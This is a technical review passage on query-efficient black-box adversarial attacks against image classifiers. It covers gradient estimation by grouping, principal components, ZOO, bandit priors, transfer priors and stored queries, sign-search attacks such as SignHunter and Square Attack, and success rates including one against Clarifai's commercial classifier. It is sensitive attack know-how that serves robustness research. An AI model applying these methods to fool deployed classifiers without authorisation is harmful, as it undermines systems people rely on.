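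SPSA had the same number of queries but used them for about 4,000 steps with one random direction each. It did much worse than grouping on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show that grouping finds better directions. Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA much more sensitive to the finite-difference step and the length of the attack step. Its perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 length of 44, compared with 81 for grouping and a limit of 443, so longer steps might have raised its success rate. On MNIST, grouping had a higher success rate and smaller perturbations.

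Grouping coordinates reduced the attack's success rate much more against adversarially trained MNIST networks. Against one trained on single-step adversarial examples, the iterated attack succeeded on 76.5% of images when it measured every coordinate and on 27.5% when it used groups of 8. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the rates were 100% and 98%.

For the attack on Clarifai's commercial classifier, Bhagoji and colleagues started with groups of 10,000 coordinates and five rounds. This divides a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels into 20 groups, which require 40 queries per round. Successful attacks took 228 queries on average. The perturbation limit was 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, twice the limit used on CIFAR-10.

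### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. The attacker collects images similar to the training data, subtracts their average and computes perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$, ordered by the variance of the images along each. The estimate uses the first $k$ of them:

1. For each component, measure the slope $a_i = \dfrac{S(x+hu_i) - S(x-hu_i)}{2h}$.
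2. Add up the components, weighted by their slopes: $\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i u_i$.

The estimate is the projection of the gradient onto the chosen components, apart from finite-difference error, and it takes $2k$ queries. It works well if the classifier is sensitive to the same directions in which the images vary, but this is not guaranteed, because the components come from the images alone.

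On MNIST the assumption seems to hold. With 100 components and 200 queries, Bhagoji and colleagues fooled Model A on 88.1% of images in one step. The full estimate fooled it on 92.9%, and groups of 8, which took nearly the same number of queries, fooled it on 61.5%. On CIFAR-10, 400 components succeeded on 66.9% of images with 800 queries, while random groups succeeded on 66.8% with 768. The two methods measured almost the same number of directions, so their nearly equal success rates suggest that the components captured little more of the gradient than random directions would.

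The iterated targeted attack shows the same contrast between datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues report success rates of 96.2% with components and 73.8% with groups on MNIST Model A, but 81.0% with components and 97.0% with groups on the CIFAR-10 network ResNet-32. One likely reason is that the component method measures the same 400 directions in every round, which gives no information about the rest of the gradient, whereas new random groups measure different directions each time.

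The method looks less promising for larger images. Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients of Inception v3 at 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They found that no small set of entries accounted for most of a gradient's squared length, whether the gradient was expressed in pixels, wavelets (small localised wave patterns) or a basis built by principal component analysis. Compressive sensing, a family of methods that reconstruct a vector from few measurements when most of its entries are close to zero, therefore also looks less promising.

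### Low-resolution perturbations in ZOO

ZOO reduces the number of variables by making the perturbation coarser than the image. Chen and colleagues write the perturbation as $D(y)$, where $y$ is a small image, for example 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and $D$ enlarges it to the size of the input by interpolation. The attack then searches over 3,072 numbers instead of 268,203. Changing one entry of $y$ shifts a smooth patch of neighbouring pixels. If neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, the slopes add up within the patch, whereas in a random group of pixels they would partly cancel.

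The objective is still the squared L2 size of the perturbation, now $\|D(y)\|_2^2$, plus a constant $c$ times the hinge loss. As at full resolution, each round spends 256 queries on the slopes $g_j$ of 128 random entries. ADAM then updates each of these entries separately:

$$M_j \leftarrow 0.9M_j + 0.1g_j, \qquad V_j \leftarrow 0.999V_j + 0.001g_j^2, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j - \eta\,\frac{\hat M_j}{\sqrt{\hat V_j}}.$$

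Here $M_j$ and $V_j$ are running averages, $\eta$ sets the step length and the hats denote a correction for starting the averages at zero.

A coarse perturbation may not be able to fool the network, so for difficult images ZOO increases the resolution during the attack, enlarging the current $y$ and continuing from there. At higher resolutions it also uses importance sampling. It divides the image into regions and samples entries from each in proportion to the largest change there so far. This directs more queries to the parts of the image that have already proved useful, often near the main object.

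In 2017, Chen and colleagues used none of these refinements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searched at full resolution. Their attack nearly matched the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner. It succeeded on every image in the untargeted setting, and on 98.9% of targeted attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. Its perturbations were on average at most about 11% longer than those of the white-box attack.

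For ImageNet they fixed the resolution at 32 by 32 and ran at most 1,500 rounds on each of 150 images. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of the images with an average L2 perturbation of 1.20, while the white-box attack reached 100% with 0.37. They point out that 1,500 rounds measure only 192,000 slopes, which is fewer than the number of coordinates in the image, but each slope takes two queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries per image.

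Chen and colleagues tested growing resolution and importance sampling on one photograph of a bagel, which the low-resolution attack had failed to change to any other class. They tried to make Inception v3 classify it as a grand piano, raising the resolution to 64 by 64 after 2,000 rounds and to 128 by 128 after 10,000. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling it took until round 17,403, and without growing resolution it failed within 20,000 rounds. One image isn't enough to tell how much either technique helps in general.

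Bhagoji and colleagues give two query counts for ZOO on MNIST, about 1.5 million per image in the main paper and 770,000 in a supplementary table. Chen and colleagues allowed 3,000 rounds on MNIST, which at 256 queries per round gives $3{,}000 \times 256 = 768{,}000$ and matches the lower figure. The higher figure is about twice that, and the main paper's count for CIFAR-10 is also twice one full run. Neither figure is a firm total, because ZOO tries up to nine values of $c$ and can stop each run early. The claim that grouping uses 192 times fewer queries than ZOO uses the higher count, and the lower one would halve the ratio.

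### Carrying an estimate from step to step

Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and compared the true gradients at successive steps. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.9, so an attacker who discards the gradient estimate after each step loses information that is still mostly valid.

They also replaced each gradient with a tiled version, in which every pixel in a square takes the average value of that square. The tiled gradients kept a fairly high cosine similarity with the originals even when the tiles were large. This supports ZOO's use of coarse perturbations.

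Their attack combines both regularities. It borrows its form from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action just taken. The attacker keeps a vector $v$, the current guess at the gradient, and updates it in every round. With $S$ as the objective, a round under an L2 limit is:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ with an expected squared length of 1.
2. Query $x + h(v + \delta u)$ and $x + h(v - \delta u)$, where $\delta$ sets how far the trial moves from the current guess.
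3. Update the guess:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{S(x + h(v+\delta u)) - S(x + h(v-\delta u))}{h\delta}\,u.$$

4. Move $x$ a short distance along $v/\|v\|_2$.

The pseudocode as printed has the opposite sign in the update, which would turn $v$ away from the gradient.

If $S$ is linear near $x$, the fraction equals $2\,g \cdot u$, and the update adds a multiple of $(g \cdot u)\,u$, the same term that NES averages. The guess $v$ is then a running sum of random-direction estimates from all earlier points. A single two-query estimate would be almost useless, but the sum improves as long as the gradient changes direction slowly.

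Under an L-infinity limit, the entries of $v$ stay between −1 and 1. With $\Delta_j$ for entry $j$ of the fraction times $u$, the update is

$$p_j = \frac{1+v_j}{2}, \qquad p_j \leftarrow \frac{p_j e^{\eta\Delta_j}}{p_j e^{\eta\Delta_j} + (1-p_j)e^{-\eta\Delta_j}}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow 2p_j - 1.$$

This multiplies the odds $p_j/(1-p_j)$ by $e^{2\eta\Delta_j}$. If $v_j$ starts at 0, then $v_j = \tanh(\eta \sum \Delta_j)$, where the sum runs over all rounds so far. The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of $v_j$, which is the sign of the sum.

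To use the similarity of neighbouring pixels, the attacker stores one entry of $v$ per tile and colour and enlarges the result before each query. Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of 6 by 6 pixels. They compared NES with both versions of their attack on Inception v3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. All three attacks maximised the classification loss instead of $S$. The results under the L-infinity limit were:

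| Attack | Failures | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Running guess | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The middle column covers only successful attacks, so an attack that also succeeds on difficult images looks less efficient. The running guess alone halved the failures but appears to need more queries than NES. On the images where NES succeeded, the running guess needed 30% fewer queries, and adding tiles increased the saving to 59%.

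Under an L2 limit, the failure rate on Inception v3 fell from 34.4% to 15.5%. But on VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, the combined attack did worse than NES under the same limit, failing on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6%. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned both attacks for Inception v3 and kept those settings, so tuning them for VGG16 might have changed this result. The savings are relative to the attacks of 2018, and later attacks that estimate no gradient can succeed with far fewer queries.

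### Borrowing a gradient from a substitute

An attacker with a substitute model can compute that model's exact gradient without querying the target. Let $v$ be this gradient, scaled to length 1, and let $\alpha$ be its cosine similarity with the target's gradient. One measurement along $v$ captures $\alpha^2$ of the target gradient's squared length, while one along a random direction captures $1/d$ on average. If $\alpha = 0.1$ on an input the size of Inception v3's, the measurement along $v$ captures about as much as 2,700 random ones.

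Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, combine the substitute's gradient with queries by tilting the random directions towards $v$:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w_i,$$

where each $w_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The attacker then uses these $u_i$ in the ordinary random-direction estimate. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much to trust the substitute. At $\lambda = 1/d$ the method is equivalent to sampling without a prior, and at $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is just $v$.

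To choose $\lambda$, they minimise the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the best rescaling of the estimate. The solution has three cases:

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{d+2q-2},\\[2mm] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2dq - \alpha^4d(d+2q-2) - 1} & \text{in between},\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}. \end{cases}$$

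With $q = 100$ and $d = 268{,}203$, the formula gives the substitute no weight if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0019. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.027, it returns the substitute's gradient and the 100 queries aren't needed. So even a substitute gradient that is nearly perpendicular to the true one can be more useful than 100 random measurements. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the best weight is about 0.011, and the combined estimate has a cosine of about 0.0225, compared with 0.0193 for random directions and 0.02 for the substitute alone.

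The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ but can estimate it from queries. A finite difference along $v$ gives $g \cdot v$, and dividing this by the gradient's length gives $\alpha$. If the slope is negative, the attacker reverses $v$. To estimate the length, Cheng and colleagues measure the slopes $a_1, \dots, a_n$ along $n$ random unit vectors. Each squared slope averages $\|g\|_2^2/d$, so

$$\|g\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} a_s^2}.$$

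With ten directions the typical error is about 22%. They repeat this measurement only occasionally, because the length usually changes slowly during an attack.

Once the attacker has the slope along $v$, there is a better way to use it than tilted sampling. Adding $(g \cdot v)\,v$ to the projection of the gradient onto $q$ perpendicular directions, all at right angles to $v$, gives a mean squared cosine of

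$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{q}{d-1}.$$

In the example with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $q = 100$, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.0278. Tilted sampling does worse because it uses one set of weights for both sources of information. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, however, 100 extra measurements raise the cosine only to 0.102, so an attacker may prefer not to make them.

The method helps only if the substitute's gradient is related to the target's. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that the method assumes a substitute trained independently on the same data as the target, and that the attack used ResNet-152, a large image classifier. This assumption is realistic for ImageNet networks, whose training data are public, but much less so for a commercial model with private data. An unrelated substitute does little harm to the estimate because the measured $\alpha$ will be close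 to zero.

### Reusing old queries

The running guess of Ilyas and colleagues keeps information from earlier queries in a single vector. ZoAR, a method that Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, propose, stores the queries themselves. In each round the attacker sends $K$ new queries, adds their directions and scores to those of the previous $N - 1$ rounds, and computes

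$$\hat g = \frac{1}{NK-1}\sum_{j=1}^{NK}\frac{y_j - b}{h}\,u_j, \qquad b = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{j=1}^{NK} y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is the score returned for the trial in direction $u_j$. The average $b$ replaces $S(x)$ in the one-sided difference, so the method needs no separate query at $x$.

On average, this estimates the mean of the smoothed gradients at the last $N$ points rather than the gradient at the current point. Suppose successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9 and the similarity falls by the same factor with each further step. If $NK$ is far below $d$ and the only error comes from using few random directions, keeping six rounds raises the estimate's cosine with the current gradient by a factor of about 1.9. Six times as many new queries would raise it by a factor of about 2.4. Under these assumptions, the best window is 12 rounds, which roughly doubles the cosine, and longer windows give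 a lower cosine.

The stored scores cause a further error because $S$ changes during the attack. If $S$ rises by 0.5 between two rounds, their scores lie 0.25 below and above the common average. With $h = 0.01$, this adds terms of −25 and +25 times the random directions, which can be much larger than the real slopes. In the error bound of Qiu and colleagues, a longer history reduces the variance, while longer steps increase the error from old queries. Subtracting each round's own average instead of the common one would remove the shift between rounds but would make the baseline noisier.

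Qiu and colleagues tested ZoAR as an attack on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Over five runs, the average number of iterations before a successful attack fell from 6,530 to 1,100 with one ADAM-like optimiser and from 2,330 to 856 with another. Part of the improvement came from the new baseline, which took 3,260 and 1,240 iterations without stored queries. The standard method in this comparison uses one-sided differences. Paired differences also remove the leading error from curvature, so they might have achieved some of the same gain.

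The reported saving is in iterations, and it equals the saving in queries only if every method sends the same number of queries per iteration. Results from a small MNIST network are also weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers, whose inputs have hundreds of times as many coordinates.

### Assumptions, costs and failures

The costs in the table exclude any extra queries that check whether the attack has succeeded.

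| Method | What it assumes | Cost | Where it fails or gains little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of $k$ | Slopes within a group don't cancel completely | $2d/k$ queries per estimate | Adversarially trained MNIST network: 27.5% success, against 76.5% without grouping |
| First $k$ principal components | The model is sensitive to the directions in which images vary | $2k$ queries per estimate, plus representative images | Iterated targeted attack on CIFAR-10: 81.0%, against 97.0% for random groups |
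| Low-resolution perturbations (ZOO) | Neighbouring pixels have similar slopes | 256 queries per update of 128 entries; up to 384,000 per ImageNet image | Images that no coarse perturbation can change, such as the bagel |
| Running guess with tiles | The gradient turns slowly and neighbouring slopes are similar | 2 queries per step | VGG16 under an L2 limit: 17.2% failures, against 11.6% for NES |
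| Substitute gradient | The substitute's gradient is related to the target's | A substitute model, queries to estimate $\alpha$, and up to $q$ more per estimate | Substitutes whose gradients are almost perpendicular to the target's |
| Stored queries (ZoAR) | The gradient and the score change little between rounds | $K$ new queries per round, plus storage for $NK$ results | Long attack steps or a very small $h$, which magnify errors from old scores |

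## How the accuracy of the estimate affects attack success

An attacker needs a step that raises the contrastive score above zero, and even an inaccurate gradient estimate can provide one. Ilyas and colleagues therefore judge an estimate by its inner product with the true gradient. To first order, that inner product determines how much a step raises the score.

### The gain from one step

Let $g$ be the true gradient of $S$ and $\hat g$ the estimate. Under an L2 limit the attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along $\hat g$ and gains

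$$\epsilon\,\frac{g \cdot \hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The exact gradient would gain $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, so the cosine similarity is the share of the possible gain that the attacker keeps. For 100 random directions on an input the size of Inception v3's, the cosine is about 0.019 and the attacker keeps 1.9%.

Under an L-infinity limit, every pixel that moves the right way adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ and every pixel that moves the wrong way subtracts it. Suppose a share $p$ of the signs is right and errors are as likely on large slopes as on small ones. The correct pixels then account for a share $p$ of $\|g\|_1$, and the gain is

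$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1\,p - \epsilon\,\|g\|_1\,(1-p) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1\,(2p-1).$$

With half the signs right the attacker gains nothing, and with 60% right the step keeps a fifth of the full gain.

Real estimates usually do better than this formula predicts because their errors fall mostly on small slopes. For example, if the gradient is $(4, -1, 0.5, -0.5)$ and the estimate gets the last two signs wrong, the formula predicts no gain because only half the signs are right, but the step gains $4\epsilon$ out of a possible $6\epsilon$. The noise in random-direction estimates is about equally large in every coordinate, so it also flips the signs of small slopes more often than those of large ones.

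If the entries of the true gradient and the estimate follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $c$, a sign step keeps a share $c$ of the full gain, and the share of correct signs is $p = \tfrac12 + \arcsin(c)/\pi$. At a cosine of 0.2, 56.4% of the signs are correct and the step keeps 20% of the full gain, more than the 13% given by the factor $2p - 1$. In this model, a weak estimate reduces the gain by the same proportion under the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

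### How many signs have to be right

Ilyas and colleagues tested how the accuracy of the gradient's signs affects attack success, using 1,000 random ImageNet images and a single sign step of $\epsilon = 0.05$. They computed the true gradient, kept the correct sign for a chosen share of the coordinates and gave the others random signs. When they kept the correct signs for a random 20% of the coordinates, the model misclassified more than 60% of the images after the step.

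Half of the random signs were right by chance, so about $20\% + 40\% = 60\%$ of all signs were correct. Because the experimenters chose the coordinates without regard to slope, the formula applies directly, and the step kept about a fifth of the full first-order gain. On a linear model, this step has the same effect as an exact sign step of size 0.01. The attack can therefore succeed on any image where the full limit was at least five times the size needed.

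Such a small surplus of correct signs is useful because the input has so many coordinates. If every slope has magnitude $m$, a step with 60% of signs right raises the score by $0.2\,\epsilon m d$, while a step with entirely random signs typically moves it by only $\epsilon m\sqrt{d}$, up or down. The first change is about 100 times the second when $d = 268{,}203$, but only twice the second when $d = 100$. With $m = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $d = 268{,}203$, the exact step would raise $S$ by about 27, the step with 60% of signs right would raise it by about 5.4, and random signs would typically change it by about 0.05. An image whose original class leads by 5 logits would therefore change class with 60% of signs right, but not with random signs.

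The figure of 60% includes every misclassified image, so it may count some that the network already got wrong. It also includes images that noise alone would have caused the network to misclassify. Bhagoji and colleagues tested noise with random signs on other networks. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network ResNet-32 on 19.4% of images at a limit of 8 out of 255, and MNIST Model A on 8.5% at a limit of 0.3. ResNet-32 misclassifies 7.6% of unaltered test images.

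*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) repeats the test on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It reports that correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest slopes are enough to misclassify about 70% of images. Correct signs for these coordinates help the attack much more than correct signs for a random 30%. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% make up about 58% of $\|g\|_1$, so the step keeps 58% of the full gain, compared with 30% for a random set. An attacker doesn't know in advance which slopes are large, but a noisy estimate tends to get their signs right first.

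Under the normal model, obtaining a fifth of the full gain in one step requires a cosine of 0.2, which takes about 11,200 random directions on Inception v3. The successful NES attacks of 2018 averaged only 1,735 queries. They took steps before they had a good estimate, so the one-step test can't fully explain why they worked.

### How weak estimates add up

Suppose the gradient stays the same for $T$ steps and the attacker measures $q$ new random directions at each. The sum of the $T$ estimates is

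$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat g_t = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{Tq} (g \cdot u_i)\,u_i,$$

which is $T$ times a single estimate from all $Tq$ directions. Steps proportional to these estimates therefore take the input in the same direction as one step along the combined estimate. Steps of equal length do almost the same, because the estimates themselves have nearly equal lengths. By the cosine formula for random directions, the similarity between the total displacement and the gradient is about

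$$\sqrt{\frac{Tq}{d + Tq + 1}}.$$

As long as $Tq$ is far below $d$, the cosine grows with the square root of $T$. With 100 directions per step on Inception v3, it rises from 0.019 after one step to 0.19 after 100. The average successful NES attack uses 1,735 queries, so it measures at most about 1,735 slopes and reaches a cosine of no more than 0.08. If the gradient were constant, this attack would have needed only about 8% of the gain that an exact gradient would give.

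The right step length depends on the number of steps. Most of each weak estimate is noise, and the noise in different estimates points in nearly perpendicular directions, so $T$ steps of length $\alpha$ move the input only about $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. An attacker who divides an L2 limit $\epsilon$ into steps of $\epsilon/T$ therefore uses only about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the limit and gains no more than a single step of length $\epsilon$ along one weak estimate. Steps of about $\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$ use the whole limit and gain $\sqrt{T}$ times as much. For 100 steps, this means a step length of $\epsilon/10$ rather than $\epsilon/100$. Sign steps follow the same pattern because each pixel's value follows a random walk with a slight bias in the right direction, though clipping at the limit reduces the gain.

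Once the total displacement reaches $\epsilon$, the accumulation slows because each new step pushes the input past the limit, and projecting it back shrinks the progress from earlier steps along with the noise. With a constant gradient, 100 directions per step and steps of $\epsilon/10$, the cosine reaches about 0.19 after 100 steps but levels off near 0.34. If all the measurements were pooled into a single estimate, its cosine would keep rising towards 1. An attacker near the limit can shorten the steps, or add up the estimates separately from the input, as the running guess does.

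Curvature also limits how long each step can be. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the earlier bound guarantees a gain only for steps shorter than $2\|g\|_2\cos\theta/L$. At a cosine of 0.019, this limit is about 50 times shorter than with an exact gradient. If steps of $\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$ exceed the limit, the attacker needs more, shorter steps. The bound is pessimistic for random directions, though, because $L$ describes the direction of greatest curvature and the function curves less in most directions.

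When the gradient turns gradually, the attacker keeps the gain from earlier steps, since each step raised the score at the point where it was taken. However, the sum of old estimates no longer points along the current gradient. In NES attacks, successive gradients have a cosine of about 0.9, which corresponds to a turn of about 26 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues report that the gradients remain correlated even with steps of length 4.0, which is about as large as a typical limit for the whole perturbation. Accumulation should therefore work on such networks, although it is only approximately equivalent to one large estimate.

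### Accurate estimates compared with exact gradients

At the other extreme, an attacker can measure every coordinate and obtain a nearly exact gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues compared such estimates with true gradients in 2018, using the logit difference, random targets and the same limits as in their other experiments. The targeted success rates were:

| Network | One step, exact | One step, estimated | Iterated, exact | Iterated, estimated |
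|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Model A | 30.1% | 29.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| MNIST Model B | 29.6% | 29.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 23.5% | 23.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-28-10 | 27.6% | 28.0% | 100% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 success rates come from 1,000 images, so the gap on ResNet-32 is five images. The average perturbations also match, with a mean L2 length of 89.5 for both iterated attacks on ResNet-32. At this level of accuracy, finite-difference error has no visible effect on the outcome.

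The length of the step limits the one-step attack. On ResNet-32, the one-step perturbations had an average length of about 437, nearly five times that of the iterated attack, and still failed on three quarters of the images. Iterating can correct for curvature over such a distance, but a better estimate of the gradient at the original image can't.

The attacks with random groups of eight pixels support the same conclusion. On ResNet-32, grouping lowered the one-step success rate only from 23.0% to 19.0%, even though by the earlier calculation it should keep just 27% of the first-order gain. Much of the extra gain predicted for the full estimate apparently does not occur over a step of that size. On MNIST Model A, the success rate fell further, from 29.9% to 15.9%.

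For a similar number of queries, the attack on ResNet-32 gains far more from frequent updates than from precise estimates. One accurate estimate takes 6,144 queries and yields 23.0% success, while ten rough estimates with groups of eight take 7,680 queries and yield 97.0%.

### Adversarially trained models

An accurate gradient does not guarantee a successful attack. Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked three versions of MNIST Model A that they had trained on adversarial examples from different sources. The untargeted success rates at $\epsilon = 0.3$ were:

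| Adversarial examples used in training | One step, exact | One step, estimated | Iterated, exact | Iterated, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, from the network itself | 2.9% | 2.8% | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| Single-step, from this and other networks | 6.2% | 6.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| Iterated, from the network itself | 7.3% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% |

Against the network trained on iterated examples, the attack using the estimated gradient succeeded on only about six more images out of 1,000 than the attack using the exact gradient. Both attacks failed on nearly nine images in ten. Estimation error can't explain these failures, since removing it didn't help. The rise in the score depends on the length of the gradient as well as the cosine between the estimated and exact gradients, and adversarial training can reduce how much the score rises within the perturbation limit.

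The agreement between the two attacks doesn't prove that the network is robust, however, since the same misleading gradient could defeat both. For example, judging by one-step attacks alone, the network trained on single-step examples seems to withstand about 97% of attacks, but iterated attacks succeed on more than three quarters of the images.

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the one-step failures to gradient masking at the original image. When they added a small random perturbation before estimating the gradient, keeping the total change within 0.3, the success rate rose from 2.8% to 32.2%. This was also higher than the success rate of the exact gradient with the same kind of random start. (They give the size of the initial perturbation as 0.05 in the text and 0.01 in a figure caption.) Neither version of the one-step attack had much effect on the network trained on iterated examples.

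On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained on single-step adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 8 was easier to fool in one step at a limit of 4 than at 8. A proposed explanation is that the network had overfitted to perturbations of the size used in training. As the limit increased, random noise and examples transferred from another network did better than either exact or estimated gradients in a single step. Iterative attacks overcame this apparent protection, succeeding 100% of the time at a limit of 8 with both exact and estimated gradients.

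A ResNet-32 trained on iterated examples resisted attacks less well than its MNIST counterpart. The exact iterated attack succeeded on 57.3% of images and the estimated one on 54.6%. This network classified only 79.1% of unaltered test images correctly, so some of these successes may be images it would have misclassified without an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues' observation that iterated adversarial training needs a large network.

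### Attacks that only compare scores

A sign step needs little information about the gradient, so an attacker may not need to estimate the gradient at all. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter searches directly for a good vector of signs. It starts from a random guess and flips the signs in one block of coordinates at a time, first all the coordinates, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. After each flip, it queries the model with the new perturbation and keeps the flip only if the score has risen.

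For the gradient $(3, -1, 2, -5)$ and a starting guess of all plus signs, the search runs as follows. The slope is the sum of the gradient entries with the signs applied, so the score rises and falls with it:

| Query | Block flipped | Signs tried | Slope | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | + + + + | −1 | Start |
| 2 | All | − − − − | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | First half | + + − − | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | Second half | + + + + | −1 | No |
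| 5 | First coordinate | − + − − | −1 | No |
| 6 | Second coordinate | + − − − | 7 | Yes |
| 7 | Third coordinate | + − + − | 11 | Yes |
| 8 | Fourth coordinate | + − + + | 1 | No |

The result is the exact sign vector, with the maximum slope of 11. The search had already reached a slope of 5 after three queries. In general, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that $2^{\lceil \log_2 d + 1 \rceil}$ queries are enough to do at least as well as FGSM with the true gradient, provided that finite differences approximate the slopes well. For Inception v3 this is 1,048,576 queries, about four times as many as flipping the coordinates one by one would take, so SignHunter is practical only if it succeeds much earlier.

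SignHunter's motivation comes from a related puzzle in which each query reveals how many signs are wrong. Any method that always recovers all $d$ signs in this puzzle needs at least $d/\log_2(d+1)$ queries, or about 14,900 for Inception v3. A model's score reveals the number of wrong signs only if all slopes have the same magnitude. Otherwise, it gives a count weighted by those magnitudes. The lower bound also doesn't show that SignHunter needs only about that many queries.

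SignHunter relies on slopes but never assembles them into a gradient. Flipping block $B$ in a sign vector $s$ changes the score by about $-2h\sum_{i \in B} s_i g_i$, where $h$ is the size of the perturbation, and the search uses only the sign of this change. If all slopes have magnitude $m$ and independent signs, the search takes about $2q$ queries to finish testing a full set of $q$ equal blocks, and by then it has gained about $0.8\,\epsilon m\sqrt{qd}$. A sign step based on $q$ paired random directions gains about the same with the same number of queries.

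Any advantage SignHunter has over NES must then come from something the first-order calculation leaves out, possibly the size of the perturbations it tests. SignHunter can test perturbations at the full size limit, so each query is also an attempt to fool the model, and the resulting score includes the effects of curvature. A gradient estimate uses most of its queries on tiny changes that have almost no chance of fooling the model.

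In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's 2019 experiments, SignHunter needed an average of 12 queries to fool a standard MNIST network. A search that ends after 12 queries is only partway through the eighths of the image. They report that across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image, SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than the leading attacks of the time combined and used 2.5 times fewer queries.

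SimBA picks a direction from a set of perpendicular ones, for example a single pixel, and tries a small step along it, then the opposite step if the first fails. It keeps a step only if it raises the score. On a linear model, one of the two steps always raises the score, so each direction takes one or two queries. With single pixels, SimBA resembles a coordinate-wise attack that stops early. It does as well as random directions under an L2 limit but much worse under an L-infinity limit.

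Square Attack places a square window at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and keeps the change if the score rises. A window of 30 by 30 pixels changes 2,700 coordinates at once. If neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, their contributions add up, as they do for tiles. Each trial shifts the coordinates inside the window by the full allowance, as does the best perturbation of a linear score under an L-infinity limit.

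A recent comparison gave all three attacks the same budgets as methods that estimate a gradient. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, ran six attacks on 11 ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images. Each attack altered the latent representation inside a diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise. It had six opportunities per image to do so, with up to 60 or 120 queries each. The average accuracy of the classifiers, which was 89.4% before the attack, fell to:

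| Attack | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD (one-sided random directions, sign steps) | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES (paired random directions, sign steps) | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Running guess | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

SignHunter performed about as well as the methods that estimate gradients, so explicit estimation gave no decisive advantage here. SimBA did much worse. Chen, Cheng and colleagues conclude that, at these budgets, attacks that change all latent coordinates in every query work best. This is consistent with SimBA's disadvantage under an L-infinity limit, which they placed on each change to the latents.

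The ranking may not carry over to ordinary attacks on pixels. A square in the latent representation isn't a square of uniform colour in the image, so Square Attack may lose some of the structure it exploits. The attacks also had no limit on how much the final pixels could change, and they maximised the log-probability of the leading wrong class instead of $S$. For the same reasons, the results on adversarially trained classifiers aren't directly comparable with the MNIST results. ZOsignSGD reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks from 83.2% to 15.5% with up to 360 queries and to 9.6% with up to 720.

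### Sign agreement as a measure of progress

If partial agreement with the gradient's signs explains success, attacks that reach higher agreement sooner should also succeed sooner. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, examine this for label-only attacks that search for a sign vector. They measure the agreement $A$, the share of coordinates whose sign matches that of the gradient. The cosine similarity between the two sign vectors is $2A - 1$, the same factor as in the gain formula. On a linear model, with errors independent of slope size, the smallest perturbation that changes the class is

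$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{-S(x)}{\|g\|_1\,(2A-1)}.$$

Doubling $2A - 1$ therefore halves the perturbation needed.

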